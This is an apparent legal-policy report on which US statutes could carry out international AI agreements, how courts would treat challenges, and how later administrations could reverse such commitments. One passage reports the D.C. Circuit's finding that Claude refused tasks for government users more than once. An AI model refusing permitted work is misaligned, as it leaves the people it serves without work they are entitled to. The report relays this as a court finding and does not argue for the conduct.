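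In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a plurality that presidents can use an emergency as a pretext for claiming more power, so clear limits on that power become more important. He also reasoned that the power to impose tariffs belongs to Congress even when a president uses them as a tool of diplomacy. The second point also applies to chip exports, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce too. It applies even more strongly to a training run in Texas, which becomes a foreign matter only because the president has promised another country to limit it.

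Neither side has a majority on whether foreign affairs are exempt from the major questions doctrine, because three of the justices who ruled against the tariffs did not rely on it. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* suggests that the doctrine may now matter less than it once seemed to, partly because Justice Barrett describes her version as ordinary statutory interpretation. If so, government lawyers defending an AI order should worry less about that exemption and more about whether the statute's words, read in context, cover the order.

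### Delegating too much power

A company could also argue that the statute itself is unconstitutional because Congress gave away its power to make law. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the executive. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935.

Some lawyers hoped to revive the nondelegation doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a charge on phone companies that funds service in poor and rural areas. The Court upheld the charge 6 to 3 because Congress had set out a general policy and the limits of the agency's power.

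A nondelegation challenge would probably fail against any of the five statutes. ECRA's long statement of policy should satisfy the intelligible principle test. The DPA and IEEPA are more open-ended, but courts have upheld broad wartime powers over prices and profits. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court also upheld a law that let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to countries at war in South America. A judge might still read a statute narrowly to avoid the constitutional question.

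### Code, answers and reports as speech

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting software that copied DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does if it restricts no more speech than necessary. An export control on secret weights would probably survive under *Corley*, because weights are used to run a model and people can learn very little from reading them. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend.

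Courts have barely begun to consider whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. The Supreme Court held in a 1965 case about Communist mail that Americans have such a right even when the speaker is foreign. Foreigners abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, so an order that cut off only them would be legally safer than one that also cut off Americans.

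Legion's complaint also raised IEEPA's exemption for information, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its outputs arguably qualify. Commerce had based its letter on ECRA, which has no such exemption, so the argument would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on IEEPA.

The government can also respond to speech claims by disputing the court's jurisdiction. In a suit over sanctions related to the International Criminal Court, the U.S. government's *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that the court had no jurisdiction because IEEPA already exempts information and Treasury had said in guidance that it would not punish protected speech. Treasury could publish similar guidance for AI researchers and then argue that nobody faced a real threat. This does not always work. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine blocked enforcement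 of the same sanctions order against two human rights advocates.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can force people to say, so reporting duties raise a different speech problem. In 2024 an appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A DPA reporting rule that covered a cluster's size or a model's hacking ability would require facts, which governments can compel much more easily. Requiring companies to report whether a model had acceptable values would invite the same objection as the California law.

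### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A takings claim usually can't stop an order, but it can make a commitment expensive for the government.

A company that only loses sales to an export ban has a weak claim for compensation. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), Americans who had to leave oil jobs in Libya because of IEEPA sanctions got nothing for their lost contracts. Courts would probably treat a cap on training much the same way if the owner could still use its chips for other work.

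The duties most useful for verification are legally riskier. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day. The Court made an exception for reasonable inspections that are a condition of a license or permit. Stationing foreign inspectors permanently in a data center that needed no license would fall outside that exception, so the government might have to pay the owner.

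Company secrets can be property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government could be taking property from Monsanto, a pesticide maker, if it disclosed test data it had promised to keep confidential. A developer could bring the same claim if BIS promised to protect the developer's training reports and then gave them to China. BIS could reduce the risk by telling companies about the planned exchange before they file their reports, since the Court found no taking of data that Monsanto had submitted without a promise of confidentiality.

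### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the statute the government uses can determine which court hears a challenge. The Pentagon used two procurement laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's action under one law in a district court in California, along with Trump's order that every agency stop using its products. The other law allows review only by the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring a separate case there.

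Anthropic won first in California. On March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures against the company, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In her final ruling in August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

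The government's only justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three challenged actions. The day after the designation became final, a Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also noted that the designation contradicted Hegseth's threat, days earlier, to use the DPA on Anthropic. She concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

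A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's action under the other law by 2 to 1. Judge Katsas wrote that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and that a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform as needed. On the First Amendment, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

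The rulings conflict in their reasoning, but the government can comply with both. Lin struck down a ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin's account of the government's motive seems stronger, because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years without raising a supply-chain risk. But the D.C. Circuit made a good point that a buyer may reject a product that might not do what it needs.

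On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

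An order that carried out an AI agreement would be easier to defend than these measures if it applied to every large developer and rested on evidence that officials had gathered beforehand. If a president announced the order as a punishment for one company, the announcement could become the best evidence against it. Under ECRA, however, Anthropic could have used such evidence only for a constitutional claim, because Section 4821 would have ruled out the APA claims on which it succeeded.

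### What a winning plaintiff gets

A court that rules for a company can issue an injunction ordering officials to stop the challenged action. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Before that, judges had often blocked a policy nationwide at one plaintiff's request.

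Courts can still grant wider relief in two ways. People with the same complaint can sue as a class, and a court can vacate a rule under the APA, which cancels it for everyone, although *CASA* did not decide whether the APA allows this. In Anthropic's case, Lin vacated the Pentagon's actions and also issued an injunction, because she reasoned that vacating them would not stop other agencies from carrying out Trump's order.

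*CASA*'s limit on universal injunctions would matter most under ECRA, because a plaintiff can't use the APA to have an export rule vacated. If one chipmaker won an injunction against a new control, its competitors would still have to obey the control until they won their own cases. The United States could then keep most of its commitment to another country, although one large exempt company might be enough to put it over a national limit. A court that vacated a DPA reporting rule would end required reporting under that rule for every developer at once.

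Legion dropped its case before any judge ruled on it. Section 4821 probably barred the court from vacating the June order, and after *CASA* an injunction might have restored Fable only for Legion. One of the company's lawyers at Spencer Fane later said the case had raised broader questions about government authority.

A court can sometimes continue a case after the government withdraws an order if officials might reissue it. Lin applied that rule to the Pentagon. But the plaintiff has to want to continue, and litigation is slower than an "is informed" letter. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Trump's announcement, which was fast for a court but longer than the 18 days the June order lasted.

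### The statutes ranked by litigation risk

This ranking runs from lowest to highest risk, assuming the government uses each statute for the part of an AI agreement it fits best.

| Statute and best use | Why the risk is at this level | What would raise it most |
|---|---|---|
| 1. NIST's statutes: shared test methods | Nobody has to comply, so hardly anyone is injured | Another agency making the methods compulsory |
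| 2. ECRA: licenses for chip exports | Clear text, no APA claims, and ultra vires claims that rarely succeed | Treating ordinary use of a model as an export |
| 3. CHIPS Act: production reports in new awards | The company agrees to the terms | Changing a signed contract, or adding terms unrelated to chips |
| 4. DPA: reports on training runs | Clear power to collect information, but courts can review the reasons, and permanent peacetime reporting is new | Using allocations to cap training |
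| 5. IEEPA: limits on foreign cloud customers | Express power over foreign transactions, but courts can review agency rules, information is exempt, and the emergency must match the threat | Regulating an American developer's own training |

The order of the last two is debatable. Presidents win most IEEPA cases about freezing foreign property, so sanctions on a foreign laboratory that broke an agreement would belong near the top of the list. A rule requiring American cloud companies to police their customers would be newer, and its opponents could cite both the tariff ruling and *Van Loon*.

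Commitments based on ECRA hold up better in court than those based on the CHIPS Act, because a chipmaker that loses promised money can sue for breach of contract, while an exporter that loses a license usually has no practical claim. If Commerce used ECRA again to cut off foreign users of a model, that order would be harder to defend than the DPA reports, because it would rely on a doubtful reading of "export" and face a serious free speech claim.

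## How easily a later administration can undo such commitments

The next president can end a commitment even if it has survived every lawsuit, because ECRA, the DPA and IEEPA mostly authorize officials to act and seldom require them to. For example, if a president promises other countries to refuse export licenses for certain AI chips, BIS can refuse them under ECRA. Under American law, a successor can then tell BIS to approve every application. The 2024 law that extends export controls to some foreign-made goods bound for Iran is one of the few exceptions, because Congress itself ordered the control.

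A later president could just as easily go back to refusing licenses, so a foreign government has to decide whether to give up something lasting in return for a policy that may end with the next election.

### Seven ways out

| Way out | What the administration does | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke an executive order | The president signs another order | A day, as with Biden's 2023 order on AI |
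| Rescind a rule | Under ECRA, BIS publishes a notice. Under the DPA, the agency takes public comments and gives reasons | Days or weeks under ECRA, often a year or more under the DPA |
| Grant licenses freely | BIS approves applications it used to refuse | As long as BIS takes to process them |
| Let an emergency end | The president ends it by proclamation, or doesn't renew it | A day, or up to a year |
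| Let a statute lapse | The administration doesn't press Congress to renew it | Until the expiry date, which for most of the DPA is now December 11, 2026 |
| Decline to enforce | Officials decide not to pursue violations | A day |
| Leave the agreement | The president notifies the other parties | No wait for a nonbinding instrument, often six months to a year for a binding one |

Freer licensing would be the hardest of these for other governments to notice, because ECRA keeps licensing data confidential. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the export limits. A few months later it allowed them again, according to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). In December it also allowed sales of the much more powerful H200, and none of these changes needed a new law.

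Freer licensing is also the hardest to reverse, because a later president could refuse further licenses but could not get back the chips China had already bought. The H200 rule caps China's purchases at half of American sales. By Khawam's figures, that would let China acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories expected to make in 2026.

An ECRA rule normally stays in force until BIS changes it, but an IEEPA emergency expires unless the president renews it. A president who had lost interest in an agreement could therefore let the emergency lapse without announcing a change of policy.

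### The Paris Agreement

President Obama joined the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change without asking Congress. His administration relied on existing environmental law and on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty the Senate had approved in 1992. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation insisted on changing one "shall" to "should," because a binding duty to cut emissions might have needed the Senate's consent.

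Obama signed the acceptance of the Paris Agreement on August 29, 2016, and the agreement took effect that November. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. No country could give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore remained a member until November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden signed an order to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again 30 days later. Trump announced a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then only the one-year wait applied, and the United States left in January 2026.

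The Paris Agreement's waiting period kept the United States in the agreement for more than three years after Trump first announced the withdrawal, but it did not protect domestic climate policy. In 2019, while the country was still a party, his administration repealed Obama's main rule on power plant emissions. An AI agreement with a similar clause could hold a president to its binding duties, such as sending reports, but not to any domestic rule that the agreement left to each government.

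When the United States left the Paris Agreement during Trump's first term, no other country followed, so the agreement continued. A cap on AI training probably would not survive a US withdrawal, because China would have little reason to observe a limit that American companies could ignore.

### The nuclear deal with Iran

The nuclear deal with Iran took 20 months to negotiate. Iran had to act first, so it shipped out about 11 tons of enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. In January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed these steps, the United States lifted its main sanctions on Iran's oil and banking, largely through waivers that the sanctions laws required the president to renew every few months.

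Trump renewed the waivers several times. In January 2018 he said he would not renew them again unless the deal improved, and on May 8 he ended American participation. Companies had 90 or 180 days, depending on the industry, to wind up their business with Iran, and by November the sanctions were back. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. Biden tried and failed to restore the deal, and in February 2026 Trump went to war with Iran.

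Iran would have needed months or years to rebuild what it had dismantled under the nuclear deal, while the United States could restore its sanctions with a signature. A government that closed data centers in return for American export licenses would be in Iran's position. It would do better to insist that both sides act in small steps, so that neither had ever carried out much more of the deal than the other.

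### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. It exempted most sales to 18 close partners and capped the total compute that could go to most other countries. A government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement with the United States to align their export controls. Companies had until May 15 to start complying with most of the rule.

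On May 13, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. According to a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, the department later told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Exporters therefore faced a rule that was still law, though BIS had promised not to apply it. "Either fix it or don't," said Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Laird advised complying with the rule as published. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review, under an agenda entry for rescinding parts of the Biden rule. By mid-March it had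 withdrawn the text, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally rescinded most of the Biden rule only in November 2026, 18 months after it stopped enforcing it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren tried to use the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and lets Congress cancel them by joint resolution. She asked the audit office whether the press release counted as a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office decided that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule. The decision in her favor had little practical effect, because Trump could have vetoed any resolution that canceled his own administration's decision.

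A foreign government that had hoped to double its cap would have had four months to negotiate before the offer disappeared.

### Goldsmith's account of a foreign policy that seesaws

Goldsmith, who helped collect the State Department's legal memos, thinks these reversals follow from the way presidents now make policy. In *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs Powers*, published in June 2026, he describes a principle that "one person decides," under which presidents can make and leave most agreements without Congress. He adds that most of what Trump has done in foreign affairs is lawful under American law, and that courts often don't intervene in the rest. As a result, policy swings back and forth from one presidency to the next. Goldsmith knows of no earlier period when American foreign policy was unstable in this way, and he expects the pattern to continue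 if a Democrat wins in 2028.

His examples mostly concern subjects on which the parties were already far apart. The Minamata Convention on mercury also rested on existing law, and the United States was still reporting under it in 2025, after three changes of party in the White House. Hardly anyone campaigns for or against mercury rules. AI policy has a mixed record so far. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months, but his limits on American investment in Chinese AI survived the change of administration, and Congress later wrote such limits into law.

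### What makes a reversal slower or more expensive

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that drops a policy usually has to explain why. In September 2017, the Trump administration moved to end a program that protected immigrants who had come to the country as children. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that this was unlawful because officials had not considered keeping part of the program or how far people had come to rely on it. The Court agreed that the administration could end the program, but Trump left office before it managed to do so.

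A DPA rule on training reports would get similar protection, but chip rules would not, because ECRA exempts them from the APA. Even the DPA rule would be protected only if somebody sued, and most developers would be glad to stop filing reports, whereas the immigrants had an obvious interest in keeping their program. A firm whose business was auditing the reports might have standing, so an agency that wanted its rule to last would be wise to give such firms a role.

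**Contracts.** The government can change its policy and still owe damages for breaking a contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held it liable to savings banks that had taken over failing competitors in return for favorable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. CHIPS Act contracts give chipmakers some of the same protection, but they give a foreign government very little, because the US government and the company can agree to drop an obligation without anyone else's consent, as they did with Intel's project milestones.

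**Matching rules abroad.** Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, after the United States had restricted its own. If a later president lifted the American controls, the Japanese and Dutch ones would remain until those governments changed them. Their manufacturers would soon complain about losing sales to American competitors, so those controls might last only a year or two longer. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would press more countries to adopt such rules. It would give partners 150 days to align their controls (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

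Allies can do much less to preserve a promise to lift restrictions. In 2018 the European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions that Trump had reimposed on Iran. Many large companies left Iran anyway, including the French oil company Total, because they had more to lose in the United States.

Companies sometimes defend a rule once they have paid to comply with it. American refrigerant makers supported a 2020 law phasing down chemicals that warm the climate, partly because they had already invested in substitutes. Chipmakers could come to support location-tracking rules for the same reason. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track processors for US government audits. Once that software is running, a legal duty to report locations would cost Nvidia fairly little. But Nvidia also wants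 to sell chips to China, which gives it a reason to oppose such a duty, and it has lobbied against limits on those sales.

### How limits on investment became a statute

An act of Congress is the most durable protection, and the limits on American investment in Chinese technology show how a president's order can become a statute. Biden's 2023 order rested on an IEEPA emergency, so Trump could have revoked the order or let the emergency expire if Congress had not acted.

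Congress had tried to legislate for years. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a reporting requirement to the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it. Another version was cut from a spending bill in December 2024. The third attempt succeeded when Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025, 28 months after Biden's order. The act gave Treasury a permanent statutory basis for the program and 450 days to write new regulations, which puts the deadline in March 2027.

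A later president can no longer end the program just by revoking an order. But the new law leaves Treasury a good deal of discretion over which investments to prohibit or exempt, so an unwilling administration could greatly weaken the program.

A president could follow the same path with an AI agreement, starting under existing powers and asking Congress to take over once the rules had proved workable. But both parties support restrictions on China, and the White House kept Biden's program going while Congress debated it. A cap on what American companies may train, by contrast, would have powerful opponents at home and might never pass Congress.

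### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Trump's decision to sell H200s to China prompted a bill that would make it harder for any president to loosen chip controls. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the original text, would add a section to ECRA that works like this:

1. BIS decides that it wants to license advanced chips for a buyer in China, Russia or another listed country.
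2. At least 30 days before approving the license, it sends two congressional committees the application, with the number of chips, the buyer and any conditions.
3. It also certifies, with its analysis, that the chips won't help the buyer's country with military or intelligence work, leave American customers short, or reduce the American lead in computing power.
4. If Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale during the 30 days, BIS may not issue the license.

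The president can veto the resolution, so the last step is weaker than it looks. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, notes that the bill copies the procedure for arms sales. Over 50 years, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to stop arms sales, and none has blocked a sale.

Congress has had more influence over arms sales through an informal practice. The State Department shows the committees a proposed sale about 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally waits if a senior member objects. This depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored an objection and went ahead with $8 billion in sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar practice would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes it. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied "Correct" to a post that called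 the bill an attack on the president's authority.

The version that the House committee approved in January 2026, by 42 votes to 2, also contained a much stronger provision, which would have required BIS to refuse every license for chips more powerful than the H200, with no waiver. Khawam would prefer notice and review for those chips too, because a ban can outlive the reasons for it. A country that wants a reliable American promise would value the ban mainly for that persistence.

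The AI OVERWATCH Act's chip ban has become shorter as the bill has come closer to passing. When Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version in the spring, its sponsors said it would keep the most capable chips from adversaries "under any circumstances" (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). By July it was part of the Senate's defense bill, and the ban was described as lasting 18 months (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). If Trump signed it this December, the ban would end in June 2028, seven months before his term does, and the next president would inherit only the review procedure.

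Events in November helped the bill. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China (he has since returned). House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that chip limits were by then in a proposed package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill. But Treasury Secretary Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

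On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the defense bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The AI OVERWATCH Act now also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.

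None of this is law yet. Last year the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, as part of a defense bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the defense bill passed by 77 votes to 20. Negotiators dropped the act after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The chip bills have a better chance this time, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. If the chip bills fail, supporters will have to start again in January, when control of Congress changes hands.

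The AI OVERWATCH Act would make it harder for a president to loosen chip controls on China, but not to tighten them. A promise to allies to keep chips from China would be more believable, because breaking it would require notifying Congress or, for the best chips, changing the law. The act would also limit what a president could offer China in return for a cap or inspections. Its original text would have canceled licenses that BIS had already granted for sales to China, so Congress could have broken a president's promise the day the act took effect.

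### Presidents can leave treaties and ignore statutes too

A treaty would not solve the problem by itself. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and President George W. Bush ended it in 2002 on six months' notice. When President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Trump has withdrawn from the Framework Convention on Climate Change, the Senate-approved treaty that underlies the Paris Agreement.

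Congress can try to prevent a president from withdrawing. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty, which established NATO, without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Goldsmith believes the law is valid but is not sure that anyone could sue to enforce it. Trump has stayed in the treaty while withdrawing troops from Germany and casting doubt on whether he would defend allies. A president could similarly weaken an AI agreement while remaining a party to it, by sending reports that are late or contain little information.

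A later administration can also decline to enforce a statute, and courts rarely review such decisions. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law days before it took effect in January 2025. President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the delay until a deal to transfer the American business closed a year later.

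The TikTok law still had some effect during that year. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores when the law came into force, and restored it almost four weeks later, only after the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties. The fines could have run to billions of dollars, and a later administration might have tried to collect them. If a president stopped enforcing a statutory cap on AI training, developers would face the same risk, and a cautious developer might stay under the cap until Congress repealed it.
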